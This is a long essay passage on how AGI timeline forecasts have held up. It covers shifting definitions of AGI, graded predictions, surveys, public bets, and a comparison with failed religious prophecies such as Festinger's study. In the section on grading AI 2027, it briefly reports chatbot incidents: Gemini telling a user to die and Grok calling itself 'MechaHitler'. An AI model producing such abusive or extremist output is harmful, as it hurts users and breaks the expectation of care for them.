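The $100 billion definition of AGI attracted the most ridicule, and it did replace a test of capability with a test of profit. AI that fell well short of the charter's definition might earn that much. But the charter's wording was so loose that OpenAI could have argued about it indefinitely, whereas investors could check a profit figure. The change probably made AGI easier to reach, but also harder to declare arbitrarily.

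The panel looked like an improvement because OpenAI could no longer settle the question by itself, but Microsoft (2025) didn't name the panel's members or the standard they would apply. In February 2026 the two companies said in a joint statement published by Microsoft that the definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later they dropped the arrangement. Under the new terms, payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026).

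These changes removed an outside body that would have had to rule on OpenAI's claim, so OpenAI can now say what it likes about AGI without contractual consequences. They didn't rescue a failed forecast, though. Neither company had declared AGI, and both could have had ordinary commercial reasons for wanting payments that didn't depend on a disputed word.

Over the same period, executives became less fond of the term AGI. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI," a remark The Verge recalled in *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. By August he was calling AGI "not a super useful term." Amodei said he had always disliked it, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, called it outdated. Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* collected these remarks and suggested that companies were giving up on the term because language models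 can't reach AGI.

That explanation doesn't fit everyone on the list. Amodei's "powerful AI" is more demanding than most definitions of AGI, and he described it in detail in 2024, well before the date he attached to it. Using that term made his forecast easier to refute. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, dismissed companies' own declarations of AGI as "benchmark hacking," but Microsoft stood to lose money if OpenAI declared AGI, so he had reason to say this whatever he thought of language models. Gizmodo's suspicion fits Altman best. He went from confidence to indifference in seven months, and he hasn't yet defined his new goal.

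OpenAI also offered more modest milestones. In *AI progress and recommendations*, it wrote that it expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. The 2026 milestone was too modest, because the unit distance counterexample that OpenAI announced in May was by itself more than a very small discovery.

### From superhuman coder to Automated Coder

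The AI Futures Project also changed its main milestone. In 2025 it forecast the "superhuman coder," roughly AI that does the coding work of an AI company's best engineer, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. Its newer model forecasts the Automated Coder (AC), which a company would choose over its human software engineers.

AC is somewhat easier to reach. A company might choose AI over its engineers because AI produces so much more code, even if the best engineer still does some things better. Switching to an easier milestone could have helped the group protect its dates, but its forecast for full coding automation moved three to five years later when the new model came out. Since an easier milestone should come sooner, the real postponement was, if anything, larger than the published one. The group also changed the milestone before either one was due.

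The group later made its target harder instead. In November 2026, its headline forecast for 2027 was about the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), a system that a company would have to prefer to top human researchers, not just to programmers. If 2027 ends with an Automated Coder but no SAR, the forecast will be wrong because the group chose the harder target.

AI Forecast Ledger still tracks the old milestone, the superhuman coder, and marked it "on track" in September. The group's own quarterly updates would be easier to judge if they gave a date for the superhuman coder next to the one for AC.

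The group also had to decide what its members had meant by "AGI" in the past. In their chart of old and new forecasts, Kokotajlo and colleagues took it to mean Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), the most demanding of the three milestones. Some of the older statements may have been about something weaker. If so, the old dates for TED-AI would have been later than the chart shows, and the chart overstates how much the forecasts slipped during 2025. A group trying to flatter its record would have been unlikely to choose that reading.

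Kokotajlo kept the same definition of AC when he cut the time horizon he thinks it requires from three years to one. He changed only his guess about which test score AI will have when it reaches AC. If he is wrong, AI will reach the one-year horizon and companies will still prefer their engineers to AI.

AC is hard to test because it depends on what companies would prefer, and no company is likely to face the choice, so someone would have to ask. OpenAI has come close. In a survey described by EconoTimes, its median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the best coding agents. AC would require a company to be willing to give up all its software engineers, rather than part of one researcher's team. Still, if a company asked the same question every few months, the answers would show whether AC was getting closer, and critics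 could judge the forecasts against them.

The group's August decision to assume no deliberate slowdown helps it more than any other change. It announced the decision before any result, but unless it also publishes a forecast that accounts for possible slowdowns, it could still blame one if its original forecast fails.

### Criteria that can't move

Metaculus writes its rules before people forecast and keeps them, which is what critics ask for. Its main AGI question requires a single system to meet every item on a list. One item is a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose the machine and can exchange text, images and audio with it, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a market that copies the criteria. On March 15, 2026, before most of the year's mathematical results, the question's estimate stood at September 2032, according to a copy of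 the page that Longterm Wiki saved.

Fixed criteria have the opposite weakness, because what people mean by a word keeps changing after the criteria are set. Metaculus's question about "weakly general" AI is an example. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick said AI had met three of the question's four requirements. GPT-3 had handled the Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. GPT-4 had scored well enough on the SAT, a college admissions exam, and GPT-4.5 had passed a weak Turing test. Only a classic Atari game remained. AI Forecast Ledger still listed the question as pending in September.

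Few people would now say that an Atari game separates current AI from even weak general intelligence. The requirements made sense in 2020, when no system could do any two of them well. Since then Levent Alpöge and Claude have proved the Riemann hypothesis, yet the question remains open because no system has scored high enough in a video game. The rules would allow a critic to cite the open question as evidence that AI is behind schedule, and an enthusiast to cite its resolution as the arrival of AGI.

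The stronger question may have the same problem. In a small play-money market on Manifold, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders bet on whether the market's creator will refuse to call the winning system AGI when the Metaculus question resolves. It stood at 76%, though only a handful of people had traded in it. We also can't tell how many Metaculus forecasters are predicting when the written criteria will be met and how many are predicting whatever AGI means to them. If many are doing the latter, it is unclear what the published date means, even though the rules determine how the question will resolve.

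Metaculus opened the stronger question later in 2020 and left the weaker one running. Rewriting the weaker question would have destroyed the record it was meant to create. If an AI clears the Atari game next month, the weaker question will close with a date that anyone can compare with its forecasts, and the stronger one will still be open.

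## How forecasts that have come due turned out

Some AGI forecasts have already failed. In 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one person by around the end of 2025, and it wasn't. Most of the AGI dates people still debate are in the future, but forecasters and their critics have also predicted test scores, company revenue, mathematical results and job losses. Enough of those predictions have come due to compare the accuracy of people who expect AGI soon with that of people who don't.

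### AI 2027 against events

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the numbers AI 2027 gave for 2025 against what had happened. They gave each prediction a pace, where 100% means reality kept up with the scenario and 50% means it moved half as fast. They sorted the 15 predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which put the overall pace at roughly 65%.

Averaging the 15 predictions directly would have given 75%, and their median was 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo chose a different method, which lowered their own grade, because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which they consider a less direct guide to progress than AI's abilities.

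The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real problems in published software. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13.

The scenario's financial forecasts were closer. In the scenario, the leading company had annualized revenue of $18 billion, and OpenAI's reached about $20 billion. But OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion around October 2025, four months later than the leading company's did in the scenario.

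The grade for the forecast of METR's time horizon depends on which of the forecasters' own curves you use. The graph they published in April 2025 contained an error and showed faster growth than their model implied. They report that AI has progressed at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph, and at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Readers in 2025 saw the graph, so 0.66 is the fair grade for the published prediction. The 1.04 is a better guide to whether the model's account of growth has held up.

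The prediction that matters most to the plot, how much AI speeds up AI research, did badly. By February the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, so their estimate for the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the start of the scenario.

Then, in November 2026, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's estimates that the speed-up from AI had moved five months ahead of the scenario. That lead is much less certain than a test score, because METR wouldn't have been surprised by any overall speed-up at Anthropic from 1.3 to 3 times, and it was guessing when it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

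The overall grade has risen too. A note added in July 2026 put the pace nearer 75%, based on newer data, and the August estimate was 70–90%. The August calculation no longer included the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss, so part of the rise may come from that change.

### Grading your own forecasts

People who grade their own forecasts choose the questions, the averaging method and the verdict in doubtful cases. AI 2027 predicted, for example, that by late 2025 chatbots in ordinary use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler." In grading their forecast, Lifland and Kokotajlo listed this as a possible counterexample. But the prediction covered only behavior that users hadn't deliberately prompted, and they left the verdict open.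 They also gave themselves credit for a passage about how companies train chatbots to follow written rules, though they admitted it was already true when they published it.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, was more generous than the forecasters were. It found that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September. The scenario came out on April 3, so developments it predicted would take about five months took about six, or about 83% of the predicted pace.

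Another outsider graded Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) rates three major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade and one as clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade). It also lists the evidence that would change each verdict, which makes the grader easier to hold to account.

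A hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing how likely the forecaster thought each outcome was. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits. That would be a poor record for someone who was 80% sure of each forecast, but a good one for someone who deliberately chose unlikely outcomes.

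In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor graded other people's forecasts and found that most of those about 2025 had expected too much. An anonymous account on X predicted that AI agents would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Another forecast was that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, but the best model reached 37.2%. The list also includes Dario Amodei's prediction about AI-written code. Taylor warns that people who make striking predictions about the next year tend to expect a lot from AI. Her list is therefore better evidence about bold public claims than about forecasters in general.

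### Surveys and tournaments

Surveys largely avoid that problem because everyone answers the same questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyzes the answers of 421 people who forecast, about a year ahead, the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers. Half expected that by 2030 there would be machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, so the group had short timelines.

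| What they forecast | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, research engineering (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
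| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

(OpenAI's o3 model soon raised some of the starting values, including FrontierMath's to 24%, so respondents may not all have started from the same figures.)

The group forecast test scores well, but expected about half the revenue that AI companies earned and three times as much public concern as there was. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher scores than the rest. Those with longer timelines were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be chance.

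In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters, with 172 questions about threats to humanity. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 questions that have been settled. Four of them were about AI test results, and both groups had thought the actual results were unlikely.

| Result | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
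|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general academic knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

For someone who trusted the two groups equally about AI in 2022, the four results now favor the experts by somewhere between about 3.7 to 1 and about 65 to 1. The higher ratio comes from multiplying the probabilities as if the results were independent, which they weren't, because better language models lay behind most or all of them. The lower ratio assumes that all four were certain to happen together or not at all, so only the least likely one counts.

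Over all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Expecting slow change made the superforecasters more accurate on hydrogen but less accurate on AI.

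Neither group's members beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or events that were unlikely. Predicting no change would have been very inaccurate for AI test scores.

Forecasters also underestimated progress on AI benchmarks in an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, according to an analysis for Open Philanthropy.

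In October 2026, Todd compared how more kinds of forecasters had done over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. For the most part, only company leaders had been too optimistic, and only slightly. He suggests that when a leader said something would happen in six months, six to 18 months would have been a good forecast.

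That rule multiplies the time a leader predicts by one to three. In January 2025 company leaders put AGI two to five years away, so the rule would give a range from 2027 to 2040. It is also untested over periods that long, because Todd was describing claims about the next few months.

Todd also graded his own forecasts. He takes part in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that the best AI score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026. It was already 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. He had not expected 97% until 2030. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year early. But his forecast that METR's time horizon at 80% success would reach six hours by the end of 2026 looks on course.

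He gives two reasons for his misses. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and he didn't know whether that would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores grow when they are low. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the same progress later takes a score from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

Todd's forecast was lower than the median in the Epoch AI survey, even though he made it months later and for a date a year further off. So even people who take AGI by 2030 seriously can make very different forecasts for the same test.

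### Decades early in mathematics

The largest miss came from AI researchers. In December 2024, more than 1,000 people who had published at top AI conferences answered a survey that asked when AI would solve a major unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054. The Navier-Stokes solution came less than two years after the survey.

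The panel's forecasts were closer, but still far off. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports that the median expert among 339 gave AI a 10% chance of solving such a problem, or substantially helping to, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least even odds by 2030, so the result was much less surprising given some experts' forecasts than others'. Todd had given 7% by December 2027.

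Aidan McLau, who was on Taylor's list, made the opposite mistake. He thought it 60% likely that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem during 2025. None did, but his forecast was off by only about a year, compared with 28 years for the typical researcher.

A survey by Grace and colleagues a year earlier had a median forecast of 2047 for AI that outperforms people at every task, which makes this miss harder to interpret. Different people answered the two surveys, so the comparison is rough, but the typical researcher seems to have expected general ability first and great mathematics several years later.

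That is consistent, since AI could do everything people can do without solving a problem that people had failed to solve. But the mathematical proofs came first, so the researchers were wrong about the order in which abilities would arrive as well as the speed. If AI can solve such problems without general ability, the proofs are weaker evidence that AGI is close than those researchers would have thought in 2024.

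### Revenue, output and jobs

AI companies' revenue also grew faster than most forecasters expected. Revenue at the three companies in the Epoch AI survey grew about 4.8-fold in a year, measured from an updated starting figure. Even AI 2027 predicted that the largest company's revenue would be running at only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may be too high.

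Most forecasters, including Todd, were right to expect little change in the wider economy so far. OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue has grown rapidly, but the $100 billion a year they were earning by July equals only about 0.3% of the roughly $30 trillion US economy, and some of it comes from abroad.

AI use at work has grown a little faster than expected. Most forecasters thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%. The median expert on Tetlock and Karger's panel expects AI to assist in 18% of US work hours by 2030. By spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters on the panel had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months.

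Forecasts about GDP and employment have so far been little help in judging whether short or long timelines are more likely, because people on both sides expected the same results. Those results are mainly evidence against predictions of mass unemployment by now.

### Bets with written terms

In a bet, both sides have to agree in advance on what will count. In April 2022 a post on LessWrong said there was more than a 30% chance that AI was three to seven years from being extremely dangerous. Matthew Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet up to $1,000 against that view. They listed seven milestones:

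- scoring above 80% on every subject in MMLU;
- scoring above 90% on MATH without a calculator;
- scoring above 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test;
- winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad;
- a training run that used more than 10^30 calculations or cost $1 billion;
- a robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed;
- Tesla cars that make fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

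Barnett and Besiroglu bet that AI would reach no more than one of a list of milestones before 2026, at even odds, or before 2030, at three to one in their favor. Two people accepted. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, both more than two years before the earlier deadline. When Barnett conceded, AI hadn't clearly met the terms, but he thought it almost certainly would.

Barnett decided he had chosen the milestones badly. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, for instance, and the trend already pointed to 90% within a few years. He was surprised that more people hadn't taken the bet.

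Barnett's loss refuted his view of tests but not his view of AGI. In the original discussion he had written that there was "a huge gap" between doing well on benchmarks and reshaping the economy. One reader objected that the bet's terms didn't match the post Barnett was criticizing. To expect a profit, a taker had to think two or more milestones over 50% likely at even odds, or over 75% likely at three to one, whereas the post gave only a 30% chance to something larger. Barnett replied that the milestones were so far short of AGI that anyone who believed the post should think them much more likely than 30%.

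The best-known open bet is between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who published ten challenges for AI in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. They wrote that eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. A panel of judges will decide, allowing about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. Ten separate specialized systems wouldn't count.

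If Brundage loses, he will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. If Marcus loses, he will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. On those terms, Brundage should accept only if he is at least 91% sure of winning. But both have promised to donate their sums whatever happens, so the bet only decides who picks the charities.

The eight-task threshold is demanding. Three of the tasks require AI to produce Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays and Nobel-caliber discoveries with little or no human involvement. For Brundage to win, AI can fail at most two tasks, so it has to complete at least one of those three.

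At the end of 2025, Taylor thought AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension task, and she graded as correct Marcus's prediction that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks that year. Marcus still put the count near zero in September 2026, but the judges will find it hard to decide whether the year's mathematics counts toward the discovery task and whether AI has met the video game task, which requires it to master games within minutes or hours. In June, Claude Fable took about 50 hours to finish *Pokémon FireRed*. The bet has just over a year to run.

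Winnings from a bet on AGI may be worth little to someone who expects AGI to end or transform the world, so the skeptic usually pays first. Kokotajlo accepted $1,000 from an opponent and will owe $1,100, adjusted for inflation, if an arbiter finds no AGI in 2030. Ignoring what he could earn by investing the money, he breaks even on average if the chance of AGI by then is 9%, so accepting the bet didn't require much confidence.

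Musk's forecast would have made a better test. Marcus reported in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that the investor Damion Hankejh had offered to raise the stake against it to $10 million. Taylor graded the forecast as mostly false, so the skeptics would have won the bet.

*Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* has less than a month left. It depends on the revenue of three leading AI companies, and one condition for a crash is that Nvidia's quarterly data center revenue falls below $8.5 billion. The bettor who took the crash side gave a crash about a one-in-four chance, and the other gave it about 4%. AI revenue has kept growing, so the first bettor will almost certainly lose. The result won't settle anything about timelines, because both bettors thought AI would develop more slowly than "AGI 2027" implies.

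### From test scores to a date for AGI

Someone can predict next year's benchmark scores well and still be wrong about when AGI will arrive, because inferring a date from scores requires a further assumption. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree mainly about how well benchmark scores measure progress toward AGI. Barnett expects AI 2027 to look roughly correct until around 2029, but he doesn't expect US economic growth to exceed 15% in any year before 2030. If he is right about both, the scenario could keep getting good grades for two more years and still be wrong about what follows.

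The record of underestimates therefore matters most for skeptics who thought AGI was far off because test scores would rise slowly. They have lost their main reason for thinking so, while skeptics who expected scores to rise quickly without making AI much more useful have little to reconsider. The researchers who answered "2054" probably belong mostly to the first group, and they have good reason to reconsider their other dates.

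Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who came third in the 2025 survey, tried to allow for this when she scored her forecasts for 2026. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, covers ten tasks, five that she had thought about 80% likely by the end of the year and five about 20%. Her probabilities implied that AI would manage five of the ten by then. By mid-August it had clearly managed two, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad. It had arguably managed two more, a simple story game and mathematics worthy of a top journal. It was still far from being able to plan a wedding for 100 guests.

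She estimated that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but didn't think this should automatically raise her odds of extreme outcomes. She had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI. Sarma and colleagues add that developers optimize for benchmarks, and that AI systems often reach top scores on leading benchmarks within two years of their release. A forecaster can therefore correctly predict a score that no longer measures much.

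In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 settled short-run questions also had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. This is only indirect evidence about timelines, because the long-run questions were about catastrophes rather than the date of AGI, and most didn't involve AI. Epoch AI's comparison is more direct, but it covers a single year.

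The tournament will provide a better test in 2030, when it resolves a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, says AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The evidence will favor the experts' forecast by nine to one if he says so, but the superforecasters' by only about 1.09 to one if he doesn't.

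## The comparison with failed religious prophecy

Critics who doubt that a missed date will change anyone's mind often compare AGI forecasters to religious groups that expected the world to end. Scholars call these groups millenarian, after the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation, and use the term for any group that expects the world to end or be transformed soon. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* makes the comparison bluntly: "What's the base rate of millennialist views being correct? 0.00%?"

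### Who makes the comparison

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, developed the comparison at length in his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He argued that Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and other popular writers on AI kept the plot of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In that plot, a perfect world will soon replace the present one, and people will enter it in new and better bodies, which in the modern version are machines. Crockford's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism* (2021) uses a broader label that also covers pessimists who think technology will destroy the human race.

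Essayists have made similar claims. Epstein, in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, sees digital deities and threats of damnation in the tech world. Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* describes a common Silicon Valley belief that digital beings will inevitably take over from biological ones in the coming decades. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, says the excitement about AGI makes him suspicious and mocks it with the heading "The AGI Coming is Nigh!"

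Ben Landau-Taylor makes a more careful argument in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026). He places fear of AI in a series of fears of technological apocalypse that began after the First World War and includes nuclear fallout, overpopulation, pollution and global warming. He thinks religious movements are only a loose match, because they expected Christ to bring a permanent utopia, whereas the technological fears were of destruction by machines. AI fits the religious pattern better than his other examples do because, as he notes, Eliezer Yudkowsky expected superintelligence to exterminate humanity by default but to create a permanent utopia if people aligned its goals with theirs.

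A true forecast could have the same plot as a false one, so a shared plot doesn't tell us whether AGI is near. The comparison matters for timelines only if it also implies that believers will keep believing after the date passes, or that beliefs of this kind are always wrong. For decades, the best-known evidence that people keep believing after a prophecy fails came from a single book.

### The flood of December 1954

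Dorothy Martin, a housewife in the Chicago suburb of Oak Park, believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. In 1954 she said the messages warned that a flood would devastate North America on December 21, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a physician at Michigan State University's health center, and his wife, Lillian. Charles lost his job that December for promoting the prophecy too aggressively.

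Three psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers. The psychologists predicted that people who had committed themselves heavily to a belief and had fellow believers around them would keep it after events disproved it. They would also try harder to convert others, because each convert would make the belief seem more likely to be true.

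In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) the psychologists reported seeing exactly this. No saucer came. Early on the 21st Martin received a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had been turning reporters away began telephoning them. Festinger used the case to introduce his theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with one another or with what they have done. The three also suggested the same process could explain how Christianity spread after the crucifixion.

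The University of Michigan unsealed Festinger's papers in early 2025, according to Bunk's *It's One of the Most Influential Social Psychology Studies Ever*. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) compared the papers with the book and with the UFO magazines of the time, and concluded that the book's central claims were false.

The psychologists' argument required that there be little recruiting before the flood failed to come and more afterward. Kelly found a great deal of recruiting beforehand. Since April, Martin had received messages instructing her to spread the news. That September, a magazine published a letter from Laughead announcing a book of her teachings, though the psychologists said that nobody had published the letter. The psychologists' own notes describe Laughead telling five visiting teenagers that only 144,000 people would be saved, in what they called "a vigorous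 attempt to sell those kids."

Kelly also found that the book treats similar events differently. In early December a man came to the door selling cemetery lots, and Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to him. The book counts this as part of a period of minimal recruiting. On December 18 Martin lectured an Air Force sergeant for an hour and a half, and the book cites this as an example of the energy she was putting into winning converts.

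Riecken took part in the events he was observing. The group called him "Brother Henry," and Martin told him he was "the favorite son of the Most God." On the night of the 20th, after the saucers failed to come, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain it and walked out. Laughead followed, and Riecken said he was losing his own faith and asked for help. Laughead answered in a long speech, saying "I've cut every bridge" and "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone. Festinger noted that Martin "brightened up fantastically" and started writing. Her message said that the flood had been called off.

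Another observer, Liz Williams, invented a dream in which a luminous man saved her from a flood, and Martin took it as independent confirmation. Williams also faked messages from space for a member she disliked. When a psychologist from the university came to check on the Laugheads' children, Williams told her to drop the investigation.

The group broke up within weeks. An observer who arrived on Christmas Day saw no recruiting and no one willing to lead. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. She went on channeling messages for decades under the name Sister Thedra, and her followers later compiled 24 volumes of her teachings. The volumes contain no defense of the flood prophecy or of the message that explained its failure.

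### How much of the study survives

Some of this was public long before the archive opened. A Discover writer had pointed out that the group broke up a few weeks after the date and that there was little evidence that anyone except Martin believed for more than a few days. In *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, Melton (1985) had already suggested discarding the claim about recruiting because nobody had managed to replicate it.

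Other scholars accept the ethical criticism but not all of Kelly's conclusions. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas called the focus on recruiting "a bit narrow" and said that Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFO belief had deepened despite the failed prophecy. He doesn't think the study's flaws greatly weaken the idea of cognitive dissonance. Stone had already complained in *Prophecy and Dissonance* (2009) that scholars reduced the whole study to whether believers recruit.

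On the point about UFOs, Kelly replies that Festinger and his colleagues counted only the specific prophecy. They never said that the followers of a failed Christian prophet should have given up Christianity. This is a fair criticism of the book, but "recanted" is a strong word for what Martin did. She denied having expected what she had told people to expect, and Laughead told the same magazine, "I think maybe it was our spirits that were lifted." Both were reinterpreting the prophecy without admitting that it was wrong.

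Kelly has much stronger evidence that the researchers interfered than that they knew their conclusion was false. The group's breakup is also ambiguous evidence, because Martin fled the Chicago area under threat of commitment to a mental hospital and the Laugheads were fighting for custody of their children. Festinger and his colleagues blamed these troubles for the movement's end. But Martin never revived the prophecy, though she had decades to do so and a receptive audience.

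Martin's group is therefore evidence that people can quietly drop a prediction and keep the worldview that produced it. It does not support a critic's expectation that AGI believers will recruit harder after a missed date.

### What other groups did

Most of the cases below come from Melton. The last two come from *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, 1997) and The Journalist's Resource, a website that summarizes research for reporters.

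| Group | What members expected | What happened afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of Joanna Southcott, England | That Southcott, aged 64, would bear a holy child in 1814 | She died. Most followers stayed after a disciple taught that the child had gone straight to heaven |
| "Mrs. Shepard's" Pentecostal group, US | Nuclear war | About 135 people spent 42 days in shelters, then decided God had been testing them |
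| Universal Link, Britain and US | A revelation through "nuclear evolution" by Christmas 1967 | Members concluded that it had happened as an invisible release of spiritual energy |
| A Baha'i sect, US | Nuclear war from April 29, 1980 | Fifteen years of further failed prophecy |
| Family Radio, US | Judgment Day on May 21, 2011 | The leader moved it to October 21, and that date passed too |

In a 1962 paper, Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden tested Festinger's theory on the Pentecostal group. The believers were heavily committed and had one another for support, yet they made no extra effort to win converts. Kelly and Melton both report this result but differ on conviction. Kelly cites the study as finding that conviction did not last, while Melton writes that members testified on leaving the shelters that their faith was stronger.

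Melton argued that believers seldom see their prophecy as having failed. They reinterpret the predicted visible event as an invisible one that happened on schedule, which he called spiritualization, and they repair the group by meeting, praying and encouraging one another. The sociologist Joseph Zygmunt had listed three responses: admitting a mistake about the date, blaming some interfering force, or claiming that the prophecy had at least partly come true. In a 1999 review, Lorne Dawson warned against relying on Martin's small group, but agreed that many groups survive.

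Kelly (2025) disputes this in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*. He argues that the most common outcome is that the group dissolves, and that scholars have missed this because surviving groups are easier to find. A hypothetical example shows how large this bias could be. Suppose 100 groups see their dates pass, and 75 dissolve. If scholars hear about 80% of the 25 survivors but only 10% of the dissolved groups, they will study 20 survivors and seven or eight dissolved groups. They will then conclude that nearly three-quarters of groups survive, when only one-quarter do.

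He also rechecked the older reviews. Of five groups that Melton had listed as survivors, two disintegrated immediately, one lost many members, and nobody can verify what became of another. Dawson counted a Canadian group as a survivor although his own source said it was defunct.

Both sides can cite the Millerites. William Miller, a Bible student, predicted that Christ would return in 1843, then moved the date twice, both times to 1844. An estimated 50,000 people believed him. When the last date passed, Miller admitted his error, but most of his followers weren't ready to give up. Some chose new dates, such as 1854, and lost believers each time. Others accepted the explanation of Hiram Edson, a local leader in New York, that Christ had entered an inner room of the heavenly sanctuary that day instead of coming to earth.

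Edson's group became the Seventh-day Adventists, who now have millions of members. Festinger and his colleagues were therefore wrong to write that Miller's movement had virtually disappeared by the spring of 1845. But the Adventists had only about 3,500 members when they formally organized in 1863, or 7% of Miller's estimated following. Even counting the smaller churches that other Millerites founded, most of Miller's followers had probably left.

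Jehovah's Witnesses have also continued after several predicted dates passed, including 1914, and many of them expected the end in 1975. Richard Singelenberg's study of Dutch Witnesses found that the 1975 failure hurt their recruiting, and Zygmunt had found the same after earlier failures. The organization survived because much more than one date held it together.

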